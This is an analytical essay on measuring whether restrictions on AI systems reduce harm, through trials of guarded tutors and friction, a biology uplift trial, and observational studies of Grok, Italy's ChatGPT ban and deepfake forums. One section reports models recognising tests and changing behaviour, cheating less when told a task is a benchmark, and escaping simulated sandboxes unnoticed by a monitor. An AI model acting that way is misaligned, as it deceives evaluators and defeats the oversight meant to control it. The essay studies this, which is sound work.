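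Suppose an image service's block stops 90% of the users who want fake nudes, and 70% of those it stops find another app. Few of them could make a convincing image by hand, so h₀ is close to zero, and the number of users who succeed falls by 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. Now suppose a filter against hacking has the same s and d, so a laboratory would report 90% success for both restrictions. The attackers are skilled, though, with a 10% chance of breaking in with the model's help and 8% without it. The last term is then only 0.2, and break-ins fall by about 5%.

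Laboratory tests estimate only s, and they probably overestimate it if the testers are less persistent than real attackers. They could also underestimate s, because professional testers know far more about getting around safeguards than most people who misuse a chatbot on impulse.

Attackers who wanted a free model for hacking could have used DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash instead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. By Moonshot's count, V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same hacking tasks, compared with 81% for K3.1 Pro. The uncut version of K3.1 Pro would have beaten V4.1-Flash by only about 5 points, which is a better estimate of what the restriction withheld from attackers than the full 9.5-point gap between the uncut and restricted versions.

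Moonshot's stated aim was also narrower than reducing cyberattacks. It wanted to avoid releasing an open-weight model better at hacking than any before it. By these figures, the cuts achieved that aim, because without them K3.1 Pro would have overtaken DeepSeek's model. But the benefit lasts only until another developer releases a stronger open-weight model, and it depends on competitors making similar cuts.

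### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can recognise that it is being tested and change what it does. In a drug trial, the patients can do this but the drug cannot. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings the institute published in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

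A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for signs inside the model that this suspicion had shaped a specific choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little indication of how much behavior changed, or in which direction. Without that information, readers cannot correct the test results for this effect.

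Two experiments suggest that the direction varies. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher peralice gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was small and used only one task, and the author calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, Fable 5.2 could cheat about a fifth as often in tests it recognises as it does elsewhere.

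OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite error in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared safety tests with similar situations in real use, where agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, and a false description of the aim shifted the rate in the opposite direction from a true one. The models that most often guessed the aim wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. Reviewers therefore cannot assume that a model always scores better when it recognises a test, or subtract a standard amount from every score.

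Whether a model recognizes a test matters most for restrictions that depend on the model's own choices. Refusal training is the clearest case, because a model could refuse a forbidden request in a test and answer it for a customer. The same applies to an agent that is supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. AISI asked Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, to try to leave simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked its actions. In the weakest sandbox, the model refused in 64% of runs. Of its attempts, 45% succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. If it refused only because it suspected a test, the rate in real use could be as high as 45%.

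Removing training material is less exposed to this problem, because a model cannot use knowledge it does not have. However, a model could still deliberately do badly when tested for that knowledge, hiding an ability it kept. Researchers can guard against this by training the model further on the task and checking whether its score jumps sooner than it would if the model were learning from scratch.

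Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested hardly matters when ordinary software enforces the restriction. For example, an image service might remove the button for editing photographs and block the same function for outside developers, or use a simple filter to check finished images for nudity. But some services now rely on a chatbot to decide which edits to allow. If the chatbot recognizes tests, it could treat testers differently from other users, and even a thousand test requests might not reveal the difference. The company could check by comparing the results with a sample of similar requests from real users, as OpenAI's researchers did for their agents.

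## Randomized trials of AI systems with guardrails or added friction

Laboratory tests show what a restricted system does. To find out how restrictions affect people, researchers have to give some people the restricted system and others the unrestricted one, and compare the results. Few researchers have run such trials, and most of the trials took place in schools and universities, where the harm in question is that people learn less. This harm is common and an exam can detect it within hours, so a trial can be fairly small and quick. Fake nudes, break-ins and outbreaks are much harder to study with trials.

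### A maths tutor that withholds the answer

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest thing yet to a trial of an AI restriction. The study involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and pupils practised on set problems and then sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

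The groups differed only in the practice period. Some classes had just their textbooks and notes. Others also had a plain tutor, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 that would usually solve a problem if a pupil asked. The rest had a guarded tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints and never the full solution. The school had assigned pupils to classes at random, except for honours classes, which the researchers left out of their main analysis of 839 pupils.

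The scores in the table come from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, and are shown out of 100. Each tutor's score is the average without AI plus that tutor's estimated effect.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score | Exam difference from no AI (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 | |
| Plain tutor | 42.1 | 26.7 | −5.4 (−9.7 to −1.1) |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 | −0.4 (−2.9 to 2.1) |

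During practice, pupils with the plain tutor did 48% better than those without AI, and pupils with the guarded tutor did 127% better. But in the exam, pupils who had used the plain tutor did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI. The guarded tutor largely avoided this harm but didn't improve exam scores.

Practice scores, a surrogate outcome here, improved with the plain tutor even though pupils learned less. Asking the pupils would not have revealed this. Those with the plain tutor did not think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they would have without it.

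The harm probably came from pupils copying answers. Pupils with the plain tutor most often asked for the answer, although GPT-4 got the practice problems right only 51% of the time. Its logical errors lowered their practice scores but did not significantly affect their scores on the matching exam problems, as you would expect if pupils copied solutions without studying them.

### What the guardrails did and what the teachers did

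The trial did not isolate the effect of withholding answers, because teachers had also given the guarded tutor the correct solution to every problem, a list of common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them. The tutor could have protected learning by withholding answers, by giving better help, or both.

A further analysis partly separates these explanations. On problems that GPT-4 always solved correctly, the estimated gain in practice was 36 points with the plain tutor and 34 with the guarded one. The teachers' solutions therefore probably explain most of the guarded tutor's lead in practice. They are less likely to explain its advantage in the exam, because the plain tutor's logical errors seemed to have little effect on exam scores. The advice on common mistakes could still have helped.

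A trial could separate the effect of withholding answers from the effect of the teachers' material by comparing tutors that withhold answers with tutors that give them, each with and without the material. Oreopoulos and colleagues (2026) used this kind of design for a different combination, separately randomizing whether 6,997 American pupils had an AI tutor and whether they had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. The AI tutor improved results on one practised item only when pupils also had to meet the three-question requirement, and it did not improve the broader measure of learning.

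Bastani and colleagues compared each tutor with no AI, but a company deciding whether to add guardrails needs to compare the two tutors with each other. Their exam results differed by 5.0 points. If the estimates for the two tutors were independent, the confidence interval for this difference would run from about 0 to 10. That interval is probably too wide, because both estimates use the same comparison group, but the benefit of the guardrails is still less precisely known than it appears from the headline figures.

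Staff also watched the classrooms to stop pupils from opening other websites, which ruled out displacement to unrestricted chatbots. A pupil at home who gets tired of hints can open an ordinary chatbot, so the guardrails would probably protect less there. For the same reason, the trial is a poor guide to whether a school ban on AI would work. The exam came straight after practice, so it could not show whether the harm lasted.

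### How the result compares with other studies

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues published an update of Stanford University's review of research on AI in education. Stanford's collection had grown to 1,686 papers, and the reviewers judged 52 of them, about 3%, strong enough to show cause and effect. In the second of two selection rounds, an AI model screened most of the candidate studies, and then people assessed 97 papers and kept 32. The reviewers acknowledge that the model may have rejected some relevant studies and that the collection, which is mostly preprints (papers posted before peer review), may miss others.

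Only about ten of the 52 studies compare a restricted or delayed chatbot with a less restricted one. Many of the others compare AI with no AI, so their results can inform decisions about banning AI but not about adding guardrails.

The Turkish result did not hold in a trial by Cao and colleagues (2026), who gave 199 American college students feedback from GPT-5. Students who immediately received the answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first received encouragement and hints. Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the help may explain why the results differ. Teachers wrote the guidance for the Turkish tutor, but in the American trial AI generated the hints and eventually revealed the answer. GPT-5 is also a much stronger model than the GPT-4 of 2023, so its explanations were presumably right more often.

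Even a complete ban on AI might protect students who would have copied from it but hold back those who would have asked it for explanations. Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked 211 American undergraduates to study an unfamiliar technical subject and write an essay, with either AI or traditional resources. Those with AI knew more about the subject, both immediately and a week later. Their gains lasted better if they had used AI to explain the material rather than to draft the essay, but the students chose how to use it, so other differences between them could be responsible.

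Counting the trials for and against guardrails would repeat the mistake of the bed rest tally. "Guardrails" in these studies can mean hints written by teachers, hints written by a model, or a ban, and the models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.

### Making people think before they get help

Mandatory friction was in use before chatbots existed. Doctors and pilots use checklists and deliberate pauses to avoid acting on a first impression. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) studied a version for AI advice, in which people have to reason about a problem before they see the system's recommendation.

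Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, cite that work as evidence that such steps can reduce overreliance (accepting wrong advice) but can also make a system harder to use. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also reports that people in earlier research often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. A company that chose the design its users said they liked best could therefore end up with the least effective one.

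Su and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran a new trial of this kind. Participants wrote an essay about the four-day working week and then, without AI, judged whether eight AI-written passages contained errors. One group had a chatbot that would write text from the start. Another group had a chatbot that only guided them until they had stated a position and an argument for it, after which it also offered to write text.

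| Outcome | Full help from the start | Full help after making an argument | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing | 23.3 minutes | 28.0 minutes | Yes |
| Time spent judging passages | 22.2 minutes | 17.4 minutes | Yes |
| Errors found and correctly classified | 38% | 44% | No |
| Share of the essay that matched the chatbot's text | 47% | 27% | Yes |
| Effort, rated from 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 5.2 | Yes |
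| Disruption, rated from 1 to 7 | 3.1 | 3.2 | No |

The friction clearly changed how people worked. The group with friction wrote more of the essay themselves and reported more effort, but they were about as satisfied with the result as the other group. The evidence that they made fewer mistakes is much weaker. Both groups found about half of the errors. The group with friction correctly classified more of the errors it found (90% compared with 78%), but the difference across all the flawed passages could be due to chance.

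The researchers describe the faster judging as greater efficiency, because accuracy did not fall. But people who had spent longer on the essay may have hurried through the second task. Everyone received the same $30, and the two groups spent almost the same total time, about 45 minutes.

Another group was meant to show whether thinking mattered or only waiting. Its chatbot unlocked after the same delays as in the friction group, whatever the person had written, including in 16 cases where the page was still blank. This group spent about as long writing but took longer to judge the passages, at 20.3 minutes. However, the researchers recruited this group later instead of randomizing people into it, and a timer fault meant that 14 of its 94 members never got the full chatbot when they should have. The fault or differences between the people in each group could therefore explain some of the results.

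### Delays and limited access

Other trials give little support for delaying access to AI as a general rule. Walker and colleagues report that Fischer and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 334 German university students to use a chatbot immediately, a chatbot after ten minutes, or only a textbook in a 25-minute session. Students who had to wait learned less than those who had the chatbot from the start. Both chatbot groups did better than the textbook group, so the delay seems to have deprived students of something useful.

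In a trial of 97 graduate students by Singh and colleagues (2026), some had to write their own hints for fixing a program before they could see the AI's hints. Their hints improved, but their scores on a later test did not differ significantly from those of students who had immediate help. In a trial by Rotter and colleagues (2026), software decided when each of 105 students in Spain could use a chatbot. These students scored higher than students with unrestricted access but did not clearly outperform those with no chatbot, so a ban might have worked about as well.

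The right delay may depend on how much time people have. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhi and colleagues (2026) in which early access to AI helped people think critically when they were short of time, but could make them do worse when they had enough time. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports a similar pattern from other research on friction, in which people skimmed when there was too little friction, and the burden outweighed the benefit when there was too much. A reviewer would therefore need to record how long each delay lasted.

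Meyer and colleagues (2026) gave 391 German pupils AI feedback on their essays either immediately or after a delay. The pupils found immediate feedback more useful and motivating, but their writing did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

All of these measures help people who want to do a task well but might do it carelessly, while someone who deliberately misuses a system has a different aim. The image service's confirmation step may stop a teenager who hasn't thought about consent, but a user who set out to make a fake nude can click "yes". The friction trials do not show how many users are of each kind, so they cannot predict how well the confirmation step would work.

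### Widely used measures without a trial

There seems to be no published randomized trial of break reminders or time limits in chatbots. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with the companion chatbot Replika every day or to play word games, and surveyed them each week about matters such as loneliness and self-esteem. The results could show whether using Replika is harmful, but not whether a reminder to stop would reduce any harm, because people might ignore it or move to another chatbot. A company could easily test this by showing the reminder to a random half of its users and asking both halves the same weekly questions.

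Confirmation steps are another gap in the evidence. The Stanford review covers education, and none of its 52 studies tests one. The trials of forced reflection are a poor substitute, because writing an argument has little in common with pressing a button to approve a payment. If each approval takes one second, people may be approving without thinking by the fiftieth payment, and an hour-long trial would not detect this.

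### Novices in a biology laboratory

The best trial so far on dangerous capabilities tested access to AI instead of a restriction on it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

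The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did this. The risk ratio was 0.79 (confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI might have cut the chance of success by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because almost everyone failed, whereas the researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They found signs that AI helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

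Results were very different for computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study was smaller, with 57 people, and the researchers alternated ten of them between the two conditions instead of randomizing them. But it used models from the same period, so the contrast suggests that answering questions about biology is a poor surrogate for doing it. In the laboratory study, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

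### What a restriction could have prevented

Withdrawing AI altogether is the strictest possible restriction, so the laboratory trial gives a rough limit on what milder ones could have achieved. In the earlier model of a capability restriction, the fall in harm depends on 1 − h₀/h, where h is an attacker's chance of success with AI and h₀ the chance without it. For a perfect restriction that nobody gets around, this term is the whole effect. It equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the risk ratio for success with AI:

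| Risk ratio for success with AI | Share of successes a perfect restriction would prevent |
|---|---|
| 0.79 (the trial's main result) | None |
| 1.42 (the pooled estimate) | 30% |
| 2.62 (the upper limit of both) | 62% |

The trial therefore doesn't prove that restricting these models would have stopped novices from completing the work, but it doesn't rule out a large benefit from restricting them. The models' safety filters were also switched off, so safeguards can't explain the weak result.

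Applying these figures to current models would be a mistake. The participants mostly used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were available in June 2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks of the trial. These models often gave wrong answers about which genetic material to order, a weakness that later models may not share. Participants may also have used them badly, since 40% never uploaded a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The success rate without AI should stay useful for longer, because the internet changes more slowly than AI models.

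Real attackers would have to find their own equipment and materials, which the trial supplied to participants, but they could take longer than eight weeks and work with experts.

### Lessons from running the trial

One of the organisers described the trial's lessons in an article for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading sets of biology test questions. Staffing was a bigger obstacle than money, because four people had to work on the trial for more than a year. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't wait for such a trial before every release. The organiser proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether faster tests are reliable.

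That schedule works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. With open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, people would by then have already downloaded copies.

The organiser also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because filters take months to build and refine. This is reasonable when the possible harm is an outbreak, but it means introducing restrictions before anyone has shown that they work, as doctors did with bed rest. Starting early does let a company randomize a new filter before anyone relies on it.

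### The missing comparison

There seems to be no published trial comparing people who use an AI model with its safeguards on to people who use the same model with them off. Zhang and colleagues addressed a related question, and 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But the study had no group using models without safeguards, so we can't tell whether the safeguards slowed people down or reduced what they achieved.

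*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) compared biology assistants with and without added filters, using test questions instead of people. Mahato states that the study does not show any reduction in biological risk, but the results do show how easily a trial could credit the wrong safeguard. Two of the six combinations of model and filter met the study's main standard for selectively stopping risky requests, in both cases because of refusals by the provider of the underlying model. The added filters contributed nothing in one case and made selectivity 4.3 percentage points worse in the other.

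A trial of safeguards could compare people using only the internet, people using AI with safeguards and people using AI without them. The difference between the two AI groups would show how much the safeguards reduce success, and the difference between the internet-only group and the group without safeguards would show how much AI increases it. Completing the whole process would be a poor main outcome because so few novices manage it. If 5% succeeded without safeguards, researchers would need about 900 people in each group to detect a halving of that rate, compared with the 77 who had AI in 2025. Measuring success at growing cells would require far fewer people, but researchers would again be relying on a surrogate outcome.

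## Studies of restrictions imposed on deployed AI systems

Most restrictions on AI systems apply to everybody at once, so researchers who study their effects in real use usually have to rely on observational studies. These can cover millions of people, including those who look for ways around a restriction. But researchers can't observe what would have happened without the restriction, so they have to estimate it, mostly with a before-and-after comparison, difference-in-differences or a synthetic control.

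### Grok before and after the restrictions

In a before-and-after comparison, researchers measure the same thing before and after a restriction and attribute the change to it. They have to assume that nothing else changed the result in the meantime. That assumption is especially doubtful when a company imposes a restriction in response to a sudden surge of abuse, because surges often fade on their own. Similarly, people tend to see a doctor when a cold is at its worst, so most feel better a week later whatever the doctor prescribed.

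X restricted the chatbot Grok during such a surge. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that interest in Grok jumped on 31 December 2025, when Elon Musk, whose company xAI made Grok and owned X, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. From that day through 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

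Between 25 December and 1 January, the European non-profit AI Forensics collected about 20,000 images generated by Grok. Its *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

xAI limited Grok's images to paying subscribers on 9 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026), though Conger and colleagues date the limit to 8 January. On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that this restriction also applied to subscribers. X also said that it now blocked such images in countries where they were illegal, according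 to the German broadcaster DW.

AI Forensics took another sample on 13 and 14 January. Its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of the images showed people in minimal attire.

The announcement of 14 January can hardly explain this fall, unless X had introduced the measures before announcing them. The subscriber limit came early enough, but it would not obviously have changed the share, since subscribers may want such images as much as anyone else. X may also have added a filter without announcing it. A simple one might have been enough, because more than half of the abusive requests in *Grok’d*, the Centre for Information Resilience's analysis of one hour on 7 January, used similar or repeated wording. Users may also have lost interest, or become afraid of the governments that had begun to investigate. AI Forensics concluded only that the fall suggested "some safeguards".

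A longer series of measurements would help distinguish these explanations. If the share had been stable for weeks and dropped within hours of a change to the software, the change would be the likely cause. If it had already been falling since 5 January, boredom or fear would be more likely.

### The routes that stayed open

The fall applied only to Grok's public account on X. After X introduced the subscriber limit, CIR found that anyone could still make nudified images on Grok's own website, without a login or a bank card. AI Forensics found that the website and app produced far more explicit images than Grok did on X, including full nudity.

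*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) describes how nine reporters tested the chatbot after X announced its measures. They uploaded photographs of themselves and asked Grok to undress them or put them in provocative poses. Between 14 and 16 January it met 45 of 55 requests, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian news site that summarised the experiment. In 17 cases it did so even though the reporters had said they would use the pictures to humiliate the person.

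Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that AI Forensics also examined 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. This finding does not establish how many of the people depicted were real.

These tests prove that displacement was easy, but not that it happened, because users may have been making the same images on the website all along. To show displacement, researchers would need to find that use of the website rose when X restricted its own version, but nobody seems to have measured that use in the same way before and after the restriction.

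Users can also change what they ask for. After the measures of 14 January, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, according to Conger and colleagues. A researcher who counted only bikini images would have overestimated how well the measures worked.

### Why the Grok figures do not form a trend

The most thorough figures come from *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), which collected about two million public conversations with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March. Grok generated an image in 50,041 of the conversations the researchers could analyse. In 1,526 of these, or 3.05%, a user asked for a sexual image of a real person and Grok made it. Excluding the 57 cases in which users seemed to be asking for pictures of themselves, the figure is 2.94%.

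The figures of 53%, under 10% and 3% do not show that the abuse fell, because the researchers counted different things. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also made an estimate for early January, classifying 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

| Source | Period in 2025–26 | What counted | Share |
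|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Images with people in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | 13 and 14 January | Images with people in minimal attire | Under 10% |
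| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations in which a user asked for a sexual image of a real person and got it | About 3% |

The periods in the first three rows overlap, but the shares range from 41% to 65%. Fontana and colleagues' definition is much narrower than any of the others because it excludes invented people and requires an explicit request. The change of definition could therefore account for some or all of the apparent fall from under 10% to 3%.

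Fontana and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the abuse was rising or falling, because all their data come from after X's measures. X had refused their request for official access to its data, so they collected the conversations through ten accounts of their own. They also had to leave out 1,436 conversations whose images were no longer available. If all of them had contained a non-consensual sexual image, the share would have been 5.8%.

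A few users can also change the figure. Nine people accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. If X had banned those nine, that alone would have lowered the share from 3.05% to about 2.4%, and a before-and-after study might have attributed the drop to any restriction X introduced the same week.

The share of images that are sexual can also fall while their number rises. Suppose Grok posts 100,000 images a day and half are sexual, which makes 50,000. If the share falls to 10% while the total grows to 600,000, the number of sexual images rises to 60,000, and more people may be harmed.

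In January, by contrast, the number of sexualised images that Grok posted on X probably fell further from its peak than their share of all its images did. The share appears to have fallen by more than four fifths, and Conger and colleagues report that the subscriber limit also significantly reduced the total number of images. This is good evidence that abuse through one public account declined. But the protocol for the image service requires a count of images made with any AI service, and none of these figures provides one.

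### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Difference-in-differences addresses one weakness of a before-and-after comparison. Researchers measure the change in a group under the restriction and subtract the change in a similar group without it:

effect = (R after − R before) − (C after − C before)

R is the outcome in the restricted group and C is the outcome in the comparison group. Suppose one country blocks the editing of photographs of real people, and the number of people who find fake nudes of themselves falls from 100 to 70 a month. In a neighbouring country without the block, it falls from 100 to 90. The estimated effect is −30 − (−10) = −20 cases a month, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the block's effect by 10 cases a month.

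The design assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the restriction the two groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Researchers cannot test this assumption directly, but they can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts before the restriction began.

X decided to block some images only in certain countries where they were illegal. Researchers could have tested whether the blocks worked by comparing those countries with others, but they would have needed to know which countries X chose and when each block began. They would also have had to account for the effect of police action in the countries with blocks.

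The best-studied example is Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. Italy's data protection authority blocked the chatbot at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban about four weeks later. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covers more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares Italian users with Austrian, French and Spanish users over the four working days before and after the ban began.

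Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change in how often Italian programmers as a whole produced something. But programmers with newer accounts, whom they treated as less experienced, became about 10% more likely to do so in the first two working days of the restriction. The gain then shrank. They suggest that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, though they could not rule out that ChatGPT had simply distracted beginners.

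To check the result, they repeated the analysis as if the ban had begun a week earlier, and again for the week before Easter in 2022. These are placebo tests, because there was no ban to cause an effect. Neither produced the same pattern of gains, which makes the assumption of parallel trends more plausible.

However, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), a longer study of the same ban, reached the opposite conclusion. It followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks. During the ban, the output of Italian programmers fell by 6.4% relative to those in France and Portugal, and the output of the newest quarter of users fell by 15.2%.

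Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too short to judge the effect on software development. This cannot be the whole explanation, because they found a fall of 7.9% in the first week, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The teams also chose different comparison countries and measures of output. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether someone had done any work on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted actions.

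The longer study's evidence for parallel trends is also weaker than it looks. Bonabi and colleagues found no significant difference between the countries' trends in the weeks before the ban, but the estimated gap in one of those weeks was 6.6%, slightly larger than the effect they attribute to the ban. As in the small trials of bed rest, failing to detect a difference does not prove that there was none.

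Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, jumped on the first working day. The number of people using hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, was about 9% higher than expected that week. These figures don't measure how many people went on to use ChatGPT.

Bonabi and colleagues tried to exclude the influence of VPNs by analysing only the first week, because they assumed that few people would have one by then, but the search data make this doubtful. The two teams also disagree about whether users had an alternative. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues say that neither had yet launched in Europe.

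The authority imposed the ban to protect personal data, but neither team measured whether anyone's data became safer. Both studied programmers' output, so a reviewer could use their results only as evidence on the ban's side effects, and the results conflict on whether those effects were good or bad.

### Deepfake forums after a law and a closure

Sometimes no single group is similar enough to serve as a comparison. Researchers can then build a synthetic control, a weighted average of several unaffected groups:

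predicted outcome = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + wₙCₙ

Each C is the outcome in one comparison group, and the weights w are zero or more and add up to 1. A computer chooses the weights so that the weighted average follows the affected group's outcome as closely as possible before the restriction. The estimated effect is the gap between the affected group's actual outcome and this average after the restriction. The design assumes that the two would have continued to match without the restriction and that the restriction did not affect the comparison groups.

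*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used this design to study two events in the United States. On 28 April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes, shut down after a service provider dropped it.

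The researchers examined three other websites: the forum 4chan and two that they call A and B to avoid advertising them. They compared each site's deepfake sections with a weighted average of its other pornographic sections. The table gives the average weekly gap over the 23 weeks after the vote.

| Section | What they counted | Gap per week | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |
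| Website A, fakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes | New contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |

The 4chan section averaged roughly 10,000 posts a week over the whole study, compared with about 1,500 for the section on Website A and about 900 for the AI-generated section on Website B. Activity was at or above its predicted level in every section except the celebrities section, where the drop was not statistically significant.

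The p-values come from placebo tests. The researchers repeated the analysis for each comparison section as if the events had targeted it, then ranked the real result among the placebo results. On 4chan the real result was the most extreme of ten, so its p-value is one in ten, the lowest possible with ten sections. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count this as significant, although it misses the usual threshold of one in twenty.

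They conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity to other websites. The figures are consistent with some displacement, but former users of MrDeepfakes probably don't account for most of the rise. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in its seven years, an average of about 134 a week, and Website A alone gained more than five times as many a week. Unless MrDeepfakes had become far busier by the end, something else was increasing the number of deepfakes, possibly better AI tools. A synthetic control built from ordinary pornography would not reflect that growth, so the analysis would wrongly attribute it to the law and the closure.

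The timing raises further doubts, because activity on Website A began to rise in mid-March, weeks before the vote. Users may have expected the law, or they may have been reacting to a 16 March deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April, returning only three days before the vote. On Website B, users label their own posts, so some of the rise in "AI-generated" and the fall in "celebrities" could come from the same people changing labels.

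The law may also have affected the comparison sections. It covers real intimate images too, so it could have discouraged posts in sections that contained leaked photographs. If so, the prediction for deepfakes was too low and the gap too large.

Even with these problems, the study is evidence against a large, lasting fall in deepfakes on these three websites. It is weaker evidence about restrictions on AI systems, because a law against publishing images and the loss of a website do not stop anyone from making the images. The study also counts posts instead of victims. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section, 86.1% were requests for sexual deepfakes, and most seemed to concern private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

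Research on other bans also suggests that displacement is common. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro point out that MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum. They also cite a 2022 study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith, which found that after two large websites for sex advertisements closed in 2018, advertisements on foreign websites increased within months, and the closures had no apparent effect on violence against women. Some bans, however, have reduced activity and abuse on the platform that imposed them. None of this research provides the share of users an image service would lose to its competitors, and a reviewer would need that figure to estimate how much harm a block prevents.

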